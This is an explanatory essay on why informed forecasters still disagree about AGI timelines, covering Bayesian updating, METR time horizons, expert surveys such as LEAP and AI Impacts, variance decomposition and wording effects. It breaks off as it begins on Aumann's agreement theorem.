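# Why disagreement over AGI timelines survives shared evidence

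## What the forecasters disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people do. The threshold is vague, and a few people think AI has already crossed it; an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the leading models of that time should count. Most forecasters still place AGI in the future but disagree about how far off it is. Late in 2026, some well-informed people expected it within a year or two. Others gave dates around 2040 or 2050, and still others thought the speed at which organizations change would matter more than the date of any breakthrough. These people read the same papers and see the same AI results, and several have argued with each other in public.

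### Timelines

Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI will arrive a timeline. Strictly, a timeline is one person's probability distribution over the years in which AGI, or some other stated milestone, might arrive, though in conversation it is often a single year.

In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses as an example Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI company sets off runaway self-improvement in its systems. The most probable single year in his distribution (the mode) was 2028, and the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not (the median) was 2030. His 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

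The mode comes before the median because the curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly over many later years. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2028, his most probable year. So anyone who reported that he "predicted 2028" was giving a date by which he thought the milestone would probably not have arrived. Ord also splits the curve by American presidential terms: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next one, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later.

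Two people can seem to disagree when they are quoting different parts of one such curve. Someone worried about danger talks about the real chance that the world changes within a few years, while a more cautious speaker says that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord thinks much of the public disagreement is of this kind, and both statements are true on his own distribution. He also cites 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot.

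The meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have shifted. Before ChatGPT, according to Ord's summary of an essay by Helen Toner, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years and thought it might not arrive this century. By 2026, ten to twenty years counted as a long timeline.

### How evidence moves a forecast

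Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch on her ceiling. Before she saw it, she would have put the chance of a leaking pipe at 20%, because about one house in five on her street has had one. That 20% is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before taking the evidence of the patch into account. The houses on her street are her reference class, the past cases she uses as a guide to the new one.

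Suppose patches like this one appear in 60% of houses with a leak and in 20% of houses without one, since condensation can also cause them. The patch is then three times as likely if the pipe leaks as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The calculation is easiest in odds. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, or about 43%.

Her plumber looks at the same patch. He knows that the pipes are new, and in his experience one house in fifty with new pipes has a leak. He accepts the likelihood ratio of 3 and ends at about 6%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which past cases to compare the house with, and a damp patch can't settle that. If water were pouring through the plaster, and that were a thousand times as probable with a leak as without one, her estimate would rise above 99% and his to about 95%. Evidence like this, with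 a likelihood ratio far from 1, is diagnostic, while evidence with a ratio close to 1 barely changes anyone's estimate.

Choosing a reference class is much harder for AGI than for a ceiling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel uses a more recent case, treating the sudden run of AI results in mathematics as a preview of what AI will do to AI research. He argues that AI research also rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and that it depends less on new theory than mathematics does.

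### METR's time horizon

Nearly every discussion of timelines mentions the time horizon, a measurement estimated by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A programming job that takes an expert three hours counts as a three-hour task however fast the AI finishes it. The success rate matters as much as the length, because a model that completes long tasks 50% of the time may reach 80% only on much shorter ones.

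In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success on software tasks. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes both figures and summarises one round of the institute's regular survey of AI experts and practised forecasters.

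To get a date for AGI from the trend in this measure, however steep, each forecaster has to judge which horizon corresponds to AGI. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that nobody knows what that horizon is, even if the trend continues perfectly. People who rely on the measure concede much the same. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Their milestone was the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo had supposed that this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut the requirement to one year after seeing one impressive new model.

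By August the same three had become more critical of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that people disagree strongly about whether to expect the trend to grow faster than exponentially as AI developers put in more computing power and better methods, and that this choice alone can produce vastly different predictions. Two forecasters can therefore accept all the data on METR's graph and still extrapolate it differently.

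### Where they stood late in 2026

Forecasters also attach their dates to different events, so a date is nearly useless for comparison unless the event is specified. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists some of the events people may mean when they talk about timelines: the development of a system with certain abilities, an effect in the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

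Kokotajlo's dates are among the earliest. He called the full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly more likely than not in a conversation that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Earlier that month, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), he and his collaborators all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

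Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's account of their conversation. He gives a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. In that scenario, AI systems improve AI research using a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next until about ten years of progress takes six months.

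Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He uses the term for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were badly wrong, and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from about three years to a century, so his median is a poor summary of his view, as he says.

Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027.

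The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a stricter definition of AGI than most: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, half a year before Kokotajlo, Erdil and Patel made the statements above, and opinions were changing quickly that year.

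Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They restated it in November 2026 with a co-author in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). If AI achieved some feat in the laboratory early, that would not by itself refute the claim. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the "normal technology" view only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he argues, no milestone that a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

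### The puzzle

Most forecasters have moved toward earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within five years, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, finds the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project from computing power. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put AI that outdoes people at everything at least "the better part of a decade" away. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045 when Ord wrote in March. Patel reports it as 2040 in November, which is a move toward an earlier date if both figures refer to the same thing.

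The forecasts have not all moved in the same way. Ord gave the same median in July as in March. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later before it moved earlier. A few years ago, his median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027, but he had moved it later by the time *AI 2027* came out. In August 2026 he still gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. He moved his forecast to 2027 in November, and his team names a METR report on the pace of progress inside Anthropic as the biggest single reason.

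Forecasters remain far apart even when they are predicting the same event. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, and by his description Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's odds are therefore between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, and moving him just to even odds would take evidence four to nine times as probable if the singularity is coming as if it is not. A single good medical test can provide stronger evidence than that, yet years of published AI results, all available to both men, have not added up to that much.

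Ignorance of the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Patel had expected a debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, but they agreed on more than he anticipated. He also devoted an episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), to critics who knew his argument and rejected it. Kokotajlo and Narayanan, whose views are about as far apart as any in the field, both gave feedback on the RAND report. According to that report, colleagues with similar training and identical data still often disagree widely about both the dates and the dangers, and much of the disagreement remains even when everyone has the same definition and information. Language models did most of the report's drafting, under human direction and review. Sarma and colleagues present this finding as their interpretation of the field, not as an experimental result, so it describes the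 pattern without measuring it.

Forecasters who have the same public evidence, know each other's arguments and have mostly revised in the same direction still give very different probabilities of reaching the same milestone by the same year. This is puzzling because enough evidence that distinguishes between their views will bring together people who began far apart. Another informed person's forecast is also evidence of a kind, since that person may have noticed something one has missed.

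Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right. Some forecasters may mean different things by "AGI" and so be predicting dates for different events. They may have started from different priors, perhaps because they chose different reference classes. Recent AI results may be about as likely if AGI is two years away as if it is twenty, which would make them weak evidence about timelines. A person's beliefs about AI may also be linked, so that revising one means revising many; Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. People who work with the models daily for months may learn things that they cannot convey in an argument. Some forecasters may also be influenced by loyalty to a group, or by a career or investment that depends on the answer.

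## Surveys: how far apart the forecasts are

Reports on AI forecasts usually give medians, which can overstate or understate disagreement. Two forecasters whose medians are decades apart may give similar probabilities to most years if both are very unsure. A survey's median can be the same whether respondents nearly agree or split into two opposing camps. Measuring disagreement also requires knowing how unsure each person is and how much forecasts differ between people.

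### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects enough data to estimate both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, which drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters (generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan, who holds the "normal technology" view, co-wrote the paper.

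People with strong views on AI may be more willing to join such a panel. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances and found that the aggregate results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences within these groups, and a lab employee who agrees to fill in monthly surveys may think differently from one who doesn't.

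The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. For questions about quantities, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below.

In the eighth round, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Their median year, if it happens, was 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

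The range "2039 to 2065" describes the uncertainty of a single typical expert, not the spread of opinion among experts. Each published figure is the panel's median answer for one percentile, so the figures would be the same whether every panelist gave exactly these three years or the panelists disagreed wildly around the same medians.

The years are also conditional on AGI arriving this century by the panel's own judgment. Multiplying them by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians that may come from different people.)

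### Uncertainty within a person, disagreement between people

An expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts can produce nearly identical ranges, as they did on one of LEAP's earlier questions. Panelists forecast the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, and the median answer was 18%. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%. Murphy and colleagues found that the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%.

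A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, puts the two on one scale. Imagine picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome at random from that person's distribution. The variance of the result has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's means

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 10 years and another in 22, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. Each forecast's variance is 6², or 36. The two means each lie 6 years from their average of 16, so the variance between the forecasters is also 36. Disagreement between the forecasters therefore accounts for half of the total variance, and their individual uncertainty accounts for the other half.

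Across all the questions in LEAP's first three rounds that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. For the public, uncertainty accounts for only 37%.

These shares depend on some guesswork, because the researchers fitted a smooth curve through three points from each person. Everything below the 25th percentile and above the 75th is extrapolated, and variance is sensitive to the extremes. Also, none of the questions asked for the date of AGI.

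In 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Some respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, so the typical researcher's 80% interval spanned a factor of ten. Answers for the 50% chance varied almost as much between researchers, with the middle 70% ranging from 7 to 50 years.

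One can roughly calculate the same split from these figures, using ratios of years so that the step from 5 to 10 counts the same as the step from 50 to 100. An ordinary average would be distorted by a few enormous answers. (On a companion question about automating every occupation, the mean answer for when the probability reaches 50% was 784,000 years and the median was 70.) For the question about tasks, disagreement between researchers makes up a little over half of the total, which is close to LEAP's figure. For the question about occupations, it makes up about nine-tenths. The typical researcher was fairly confident on that question, placing 80% of the probability between 40 and 100 years, but the middle 70% of answers for the 50% point ranged from 20 to 200 years. The split is therefore not always close to even, and the phrasing of a question can change how much of the total comes from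 disagreement between researchers rather than from each researcher's own uncertainty.

Adamczewski also combined the two questions. The median researcher then gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, but a quarter of researchers put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. He recommends publishing a range like this with the headline, along with at least two points on the aggregate curve, instead of only the year when experts expect the chance to reach 50%.

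### Progress in AI, or its effects

People who agree about what AI will be able to do may still disagree about how it will affect the world. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capabilities in 2030. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and better than humans at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. Respondents then forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and within each scenario.

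This design allows the law of total variance to be applied more finely, splitting the variance into three parts. For the economists' forecasts of US GDP growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about whether it will arrive. A 2025 analysis by Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion.

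Economists disagree about AI progress, despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, and the rapid one between about 7% and 20%. These differences barely affect their growth forecasts because they expect AI progress to affect growth only modestly. Their median forecast for annual growth to 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. An economist with these forecasts who went from dismissing rapid progress to expecting it would raise their growth forecast by about a percentage point.

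The paper may understate the role of AI progress, though probably not by enough to reverse the result. The decomposition merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement about effects. The growth forecasts for those scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so this can't explain much of the 16%. Respondents may also have pictured different machines when they read the description of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but judge from the written explanations that most respondents had something similar in mind.

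The finding matters most for timelines when the milestone is defined by AI's effects. Ord's definition of transformative AI includes a doubling of the rate of scientific and technological progress, so two people could agree on what every future model will be able to do and still give different dates for transformative AI. Kokotajlo's milestone concerns only what AI can do, which leaves much less room for such disagreement.

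### Forecasts that overlap

With only two or three forecasters, one can compare the whole probability curves. A simple measure is the overlap between two curves, found by adding up the lower of the two probabilities for each year. The overlap ranges from 0%, when the forecasts give no probability to any of the same years, to 100%, when they are identical.

The best-known comparison of this kind is *AI Timelines* (2023), a three-hour written dialogue in which Habryka brought together Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra (of the funder Open Philanthropy) and Erdil (of the research group Epoch). Their median estimates of the time until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. The dialogue opens with graphs of their distributions, but Habryka describes these as very rough, especially at the two ends,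 so they shouldn't be used to judge exactly how much the forecasts overlap.

Erdil's comments in the dialogue are more informative than his graph. Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a model in which the date depends on how much computing power AGI requires and when developers will have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the amount required was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, he would think this type of model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said his forecast would roughly match Cotra's if the model was right. If it was wrong in an important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would forecast much longer timelines.

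By that account, about half of Erdil's probability was spread over the years in the same way as Cotra's, so their curves must have overlapped by at least about 50%, even though his median was 40 years and hers was 13. Most of that gap came from his doubt about a model that she trusted more.

Two forecasts can share most of their probability even when their medians are far apart. Most timelines have roughly the lopsided form of a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped when years are measured as ratios. In a hypothetical pair of lognormal forecasts, one has a median of 4 years, the other has a median of 12, and both have a standard deviation of 1.3 on the natural-log scale. Each forecast's 80% interval runs from about a fifth of its median to a little over five times its median. The two forecasts have 67% of their probability in common, calculated as 2Φ(−ln 3 ÷ 2.6), where Φ(x) is the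 share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The example is close to two real forecasts from early 2026. Kokotajlo's had a median four years away and an 80% interval of about 1 to 25 years, while Ord's had a median twelve years away and an interval of 3 to 100 years.

It is also close to a typical pair from a panel like LEAP. When uncertainty and disagreement contribute equally, and every member's forecast is a bell curve of the same width, the forecasts of two members picked at random typically overlap by about 60%. Most pairs of experts can therefore share more than half of their probability even when disagreement contributes as much as uncertainty.

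### Where they still conflict

A large overlap does not make a disagreement small, because the remaining third can fall on the years that people care about most. These are the probabilities that the two made-up forecasts give to arrival within a stated time:

| Arrival within | Median of 4 years | Median of 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | 3% |
| 3 years | 41% | 14% |
| 7 years | 67% | 34% |
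| 20 years | 89% | 65% |

The first forecaster's probability for the next three years is nearly three times the second's. The published forecasts show the same ratio, but both probabilities are lower. Kokotajlo gave 28% for arrival before the presidential term ends in January 2029, while Ord's interval implies about 10% for the next three years. They were forecasting different milestones, so some of that difference may come from their definitions.

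Waiting three years would do little to settle which forecast is right. The probability of three years without AGI is 59% on the first made-up forecast and 86% on the second, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. After three such years, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely would be 59% confident in the slower one. If AGI did arrive within the three years, the ratio would be 2.9 in favour of the faster forecast, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive.

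In his Forethought essay, Ord suggests that much of the public disagreement comes from people quoting different parts of the same curve. That explanation fits people whose curves are alike, since they agree about dates and are arguing only about what to emphasize.

But the cautious speaker's claim, that ten to twenty years is likelier than two or three, is true on Ord's curve and false on Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo put 28% on the period up to January 2029 and only 24% on everything after January 2037, with about 10 points of that after 2050. He therefore can't have put more than about 17% on the period from ten to twenty years ahead, even counting a share of the probability he gave the presidential term ending in January 2037. Someone who makes the claim disagrees with him about the probabilities themselves, however much their curves overlap. Ord's suggestion explains why some public arguments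 sound more heated than the numbers justify, but it doesn't reconcile his forecast with Kokotajlo's.

The gap also affects practical decisions. Ord considers whether it is still worth writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so he expects to lose a fifth of the book's value and still thinks it worth writing. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the chance that AI arrives before the book has had its effect is more than half.

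## Survey wording: how much depends on what counts as AGI

A survey can measure how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI by giving two similar groups different versions of the same question. Comparing two forecasters such as Ord and Kokotajlo can't show this, because they differ in many other ways too.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *FAQ* on survey methods describes the procedure. For the 2023 survey, the project wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. It randomly assigned them different versions of many questions. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that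 for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents were randomly assigned to forecast when machines could do either every task or every occupation. Assuming that science continues without major disruption, the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Because the groups were assigned at random, the 69-year difference can't come from one group being more optimistic about AI.

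The gap between the two dates is also hard to defend as a difference between the milestones. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, since both questions are about what machines could do. A nurse also has to notice which task needs doing next, but that is itself a task, so it doesn't show that a job is more than its tasks. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers really expect AI to become better than people at everything, including AI research, and then to sit unused for generations.

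More likely, many of the researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of. Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The gap is also too persistent to be a fluke. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of full automation within 100 years, while the combined forecast gave the same chance of machines being able to do every task within 45 years.

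### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have been reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within a stated number of years. Someone with a clear probability curve in mind would describe the same curve either way.

The researchers as a group did not. These are the median answers that Adamczewski reports from 2023:

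| Milestone | Years until the chance is 50% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

On the question about tasks, asking respondents for a probability instead of a year doubled the time to even odds. Respondents who supplied a year put even odds at 20 years, while those who supplied a probability gave only a 30% chance by then, and their median answer reached 50% at 40 years. The same effect appeared for much easier milestones, such as automating the job of a retail salesperson.

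Which answers get publicized also matters. Adamczewski found that the tasks result had been reported far more widely than the occupations result. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that its headline date is biased because it leaves out the occupations question. When Adamczewski combined the two questions and aggregated the answers differently, the 2023 survey's median was 2073, 26 years later than the widely quoted 2047.

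The most recent survey in the series is from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates have moved earlier again. Even these answers are out of date. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

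### The share that comes from wording

The law of total variance can also separate the effect of wording from disagreement between people. If half of the 2023 answers for the 50% point came from each question, the difference between the medians of 20 and 70 years contributes a variance of (ln 70 − ln 20)² ÷ 4, or about 0.39, on the scale of ratios used earlier. If the answers to each question follow a bell curve on this scale, the middle-70% ranges given earlier (7 to 50 years for tasks, 20 to 200 for occupations) imply an average variance within questions of about 1.07.

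Wording then accounts for 0.39 ÷ (0.39 + 1.07), or about 27% of the total. The other 73% is disagreement among researchers who answered the same question.

This is a rough estimate for one pair of questions. Wording probably has less effect on people like Kokotajlo and Erdil, who know the subject well enough to notice when a question has changed. Their problem is instead that each chooses what to forecast.

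### The milestones of 2026

Some forecasts don't specify a milestone. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, made nine predictions for the following twelve months, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (the title asks whether the prediction will be graded), notes that Benaich scores his predictions every year and requires every stated condition to be met. This prediction has no stated conditions, because the report doesn't define AGI.

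Other forecasts in 2026 used definitions that differ in several ways at once:

| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Cost or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional | On sale, at no more than five times the human cost |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Software engineering at an AI company | The company would sooner lay off all its engineers than give up AI for coding | None stated |
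| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts | None stated |
| Erdil's full automation | All work, or all remote work, depending on the account | AI can replace the workers | None stated |
| "AGI 2027" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave later medians for the top-expert milestone. Treating "Kokotajlo says 2028" as a date for AGI confuses automating one profession with automating nearly all of them.

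Surveys can define the same or nearly the same term differently. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for "human-level machine intelligence" is 2030. AI Impacts uses a nearly identical term for its 2047 milestone, but its definition includes physical tasks, while the AI Futures Project's covers only cognitive ones. The two groups of respondents also differ, so the results don't show how much of the 17-year gap is due to the definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in two ways on a single page. The main text uses a 90th-percentile professional as the standard, while a footnote refers to "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks.

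Definitions can't explain every gap. Early in the year, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything was 2030. The LEAP experts' median for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. LEAP's standard of performance is lower, but the system must also be on sale at an acceptable price, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Definitions alone could account for the twenty years only if a system that matched top experts stayed off the market, cost too much, or went unrecognized for about two decades. Few people on either side expect that, so most of this gap must be a real disagreement about AI.

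### The claim that AGI is already here

The *Nature* article of February 2026 that counted the leading models as AGI conflicts with these forecasts much less than it seems to. LEAP's panel answered two to three months after it appeared, and the experts' median answers imply only about a 20% chance that a majority of the panel would recognize AGI by 2039. Evidently most of them didn't think the models of that spring met the institute's definition. This may be because the median expert didn't expect a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time until 2030, and many professional projects take far longer than eight hours.

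A reader could accept the article's use of "AGI" without changing any of these forecasts, because calling a model AGI doesn't affect when a company can do without its engineers. But "when will AGI arrive?" would then be a useless question for comparing that reader's forecasts with anyone else's.

Disputes of this kind can also arise when the standard for AGI changes over time. Professionals in 2040 will probably use AI and achieve much more than they do now, so outperforming them would be harder than outperforming professionals today. LEAP avoids this by comparing AI with what professionals could do in 2025.

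### A question about a vote

A precise definition is little help if respondents misread the question. In its first round, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at that time. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

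Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the experts had never given such a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the pseudonymous writer titotal distinguishes three questions that the report had conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it, which is the question LEAP had asked.

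An example adapted from titotal's shows how much this can matter. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If another panelist expected the same of her colleagues but answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance.

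Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. Some of the answers may therefore be ordinary probabilities, but nobody can tell which.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that it can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked for the probability of the scenario itself. That seems right, since a forecast of a vote mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the other panelists. LEAP's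 AGI question mixes the two as well, because it asks when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. An expert who thought the panel would be slow to acknowledge AGI would give a later date for that reason alone.

Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was too fast. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents who expected less had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. They had all read the same detailed description but disagreed about what AI could do at the time, and a better definition of the future scenario can't settle that disagreement.

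### When everyone answers the same question

In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated the probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 20 years. The middle 70% of their answers ranged from 4% to 75%, and from 10% to 95% when the period was 40 years. Adamczewski found an even sharper split over whether every occupation would be automated by 2100, where one large cluster of researchers put the probability near 0% and another put it near 100%.

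Vagueness about "every task" or "any occupation" may explain some of the spread in answers, but the spread is nearly as wide for a single familiar job. Asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 30% to 90%.

Close collaborators can differ too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition of an Automated Coder and the same forecasting model, which they had helped to build, but Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. They disagreed about some of the model's inputs, including how quickly METR's time horizon was doubling, which Kokotajlo put at every 4 months and Lifland at every 4.5.

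## Theorems: when rational people cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that ideally rational people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. So even the two-year disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, which few people would find strange, needs an explanation. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis read Aumann's paper as students, and they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

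### Aumann's theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same prior. They then learn different things, and each arrives at a probability for some event. If the two probabilities are common knowledge (both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end), the probabilities are equal. This holds even if neither person knows what the other learned.

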